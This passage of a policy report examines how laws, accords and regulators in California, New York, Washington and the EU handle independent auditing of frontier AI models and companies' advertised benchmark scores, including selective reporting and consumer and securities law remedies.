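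Scores could give readers more information than the label "independent". An evaluator that gets 10% of its income from AI companies could score higher for independence than one that gets 60%. But the AI Office would need to keep scores for independence and expertise separate. Otherwise, a high score for expertise could make up for a low one for independence, and a firm with excellent engineers could pass while depending on the company it tests.

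### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far it involved third-party evaluators, though it could comply by saying that it involved none.

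The law bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The ban would cover a company that invented a low score on a biological weapons test, but not one that invented a high score in mathematics.

The law still allows flattering wording. For example, METR criticised Anthropic's public claim about how much AI speeds up its research, but the wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, and a court seems very unlikely to find it materially misleading.

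Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. If it expected a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would be at most $100,000, so a violation that gained it more than that could still be profitable, though bad publicity might cost it far more than the penalty.

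SB 53 is stricter about redactions than some private contracts. A company can remove trade secrets and security information from its published documents, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. That description gives the public something like the right METR negotiated with Anthropic, to know that a company has removed part of the evidence.

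California has since turned its attention to evaluators themselves. Johnson reported in October 2026 that the state wants mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves and how it can go wrong. Ordinary California statutes take effect the January after they pass, so an audit requirement passed in 2026 would normally not apply before 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's model. It adds higher penalties for repeat violations and a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, but it does not add an audit requirement.

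### Secret tests and a public accord in Washington

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June went further, telling security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and use it to identify "covered frontier models". Companies that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside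 expert to catch mistakes.

The government finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, as ordered, and briefed companies a few days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House wouldn't say whether it would ever publish the framework. That week, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. A company that hasn't seen the rules can't easily decide whether to take part. In September, a coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to release the framework.

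The government could keep the benchmark's questions classified to prevent contamination and still publish the scoring rule's general design, the margin of error and the number of models tested. Without such details, outsiders can't judge whether the benchmark measures hacking ability at all.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

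The accord's short clause on outsiders calls for independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could do this properly without opening a benchmark log. The accord might lead someone to check that a company ran its hacking tests, but it gives nobody a reason to check the coding score in the launch announcement.

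Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The clause's text confirms this. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and is then hired to assess them. Nothing in the clause rules that out, apart from the word "independent".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors could start a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. That could work well if they help show where standards are missing, but an auditor who helps write the standards would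 later be checking its own work.

### Bills that would license verifiers

Congress had not passed any of these proposals into law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which would license private verifiers, was still a bill. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June, a version lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It has one section on audits by "independent verification organizations" and another that would protect whistleblowers.

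OpenAI has proposed a plan for a federal framework whose main requirements include third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that these requirements depend on steps the plan doesn't spell out. Even if a law sets a deadline for an audit, the audit won't mean much until someone has settled what auditors should measure and which auditors are competent.

Licensing would at least settle who qualifies, which the accord leaves open. But both texts concern how developers manage AI risks. Even if they passed, a company could presumably keep choosing its best result from eight runs of a coding benchmark without any verifier checking that choice.

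### Can a company advertise a false score?

Ordinary capability scores fall under the same general laws as claims about cars or toothpaste. These laws allow regulators, competitors and investors to act after a score is published, but don't require a check beforehand.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that Workado's model had been built for academic writing. The advertised claim failed the fourth requirement, that the conclusion follows from the test. Asking the three questions that Stanford HAI designed for policymakers would have exposed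 the problem quickly.

A first case over unsupported claims usually ends with an order to stop making them, and the company is fined only if it breaks the order. It may therefore keep most of what it gained from the false claim.

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false or misleading advertising. They have to show that the advertising probably harmed them. If an advertisement relies on test results, a competitor can win by showing that the tests don't support the claim. A lawsuit also gives the competitor a legal right to demand relevant documents, which few outside evaluators have. These could include the logs, the list of unreported runs and the training environments. Vague boasts are usually safe from such lawsuits, so "the world's smartest model" carries less legal risk than "60% on B". AI companies may hesitate to sue because the defendant could demand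 their test records in return.

European law is stricter about comparisons. Under the EU's directive on misleading and comparative advertising, a comparison with a competitor must be objective and use relevant, verifiable and representative features. A company that ran twelve benchmarks and published only the four it won would struggle to show that those four were representative. Courts and authorities can also require advertisers to prove their factual claims, which helps outsiders who can't see the training data. But the national authorities and courts that enforce these rules may have nobody who can read an evaluation log.

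Securities law prohibits a company that sells shares from making false statements to investors about important facts, or leaving out facts when the omission makes its other statements misleading. Selective reporting could break the second rule if, for example, a company tells investors that its model scored 60% and leaves out seven lower scores, even though the 60% is accurate. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. A coding score that was a few points too high would rarely be important enough on its own to support a claim.

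The rules are tougher when a company first sells shares to the public, because it is then liable for important false statements in its registration document, even if they were honest mistakes. Experts who agreed to be named in the document can also be liable for the parts they prepared or certified. An evaluator whose report appeared there with its consent might therefore have to defend its work in court. That risk would give it a stronger reason to check the company's figures carefully than almost any other American rule would.

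In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. It is simpler to establish whether an adviser uses a certain technology than whether a benchmark's test setup was fair, because experts can disagree about fairness.

### Should governments do the checking?

The strongest reason to use government testers is that they can have powers and information that private evaluators lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence. OpenAI has an interest in which government regulates it, but it's true that a nonprofit can't compare a model's answers with secret weapons research. The European Commission also has a legal right to access models, while CAISI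 depends largely on agreements that companies could decline to renew.

CAISI's capacity is limited. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends giving it at least $84 million a year, while the industry fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would collect $60 million to $300 million a year from six large developers. Even the recommended budget would therefore be modest, and CAISI also has to write guidance and advise officials. It would make little sense to spend much of that money rechecking advertised coding scores when the same staff could be testing whether a model helps people build weapons.

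Political pressure is harder to fix with money. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Officials who work for a president with that view may be reluctant to announce that a leading American model failed a test. They could also face pressure to be harsh on a foreign model or on a company that has annoyed the White House. There is no public evidence that either has happened with the classified hacking benchmark, but the public cannot find out while the results stay secret.

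The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models against the standard before the agencies decide, which would add a second set of experts to the process. These centres can take on little outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, which would keep the extra cost and delay manageable. But the Defense Department funds several of them, so they would be less protected from political pressure than from commercial pressure.

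In the European system, the Commission writes standards, tests models and imposes fines. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the evidence. It can also challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A company therefore has both the ability and a reason to expose an evaluation that is too harsh. But a company that passes has no reason to complain, so nobody outside the Commission gets comparable access to an evaluation that is too lenient. Publishing a summary of every finished evaluation, as Uuk proposed, would let other researchers look for evaluations that were too lenient.

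For ordinary benchmark scores, government testers may be more useful as advisers than as the main checkers. CAISI has the technical knowledge to test AI models but no general power to demand a company's records. The FTC has that power but doesn't specialise in testing models, so if it suspected that a company had hidden seven test runs, it could obtain the logs and ask CAISI to interpret them.
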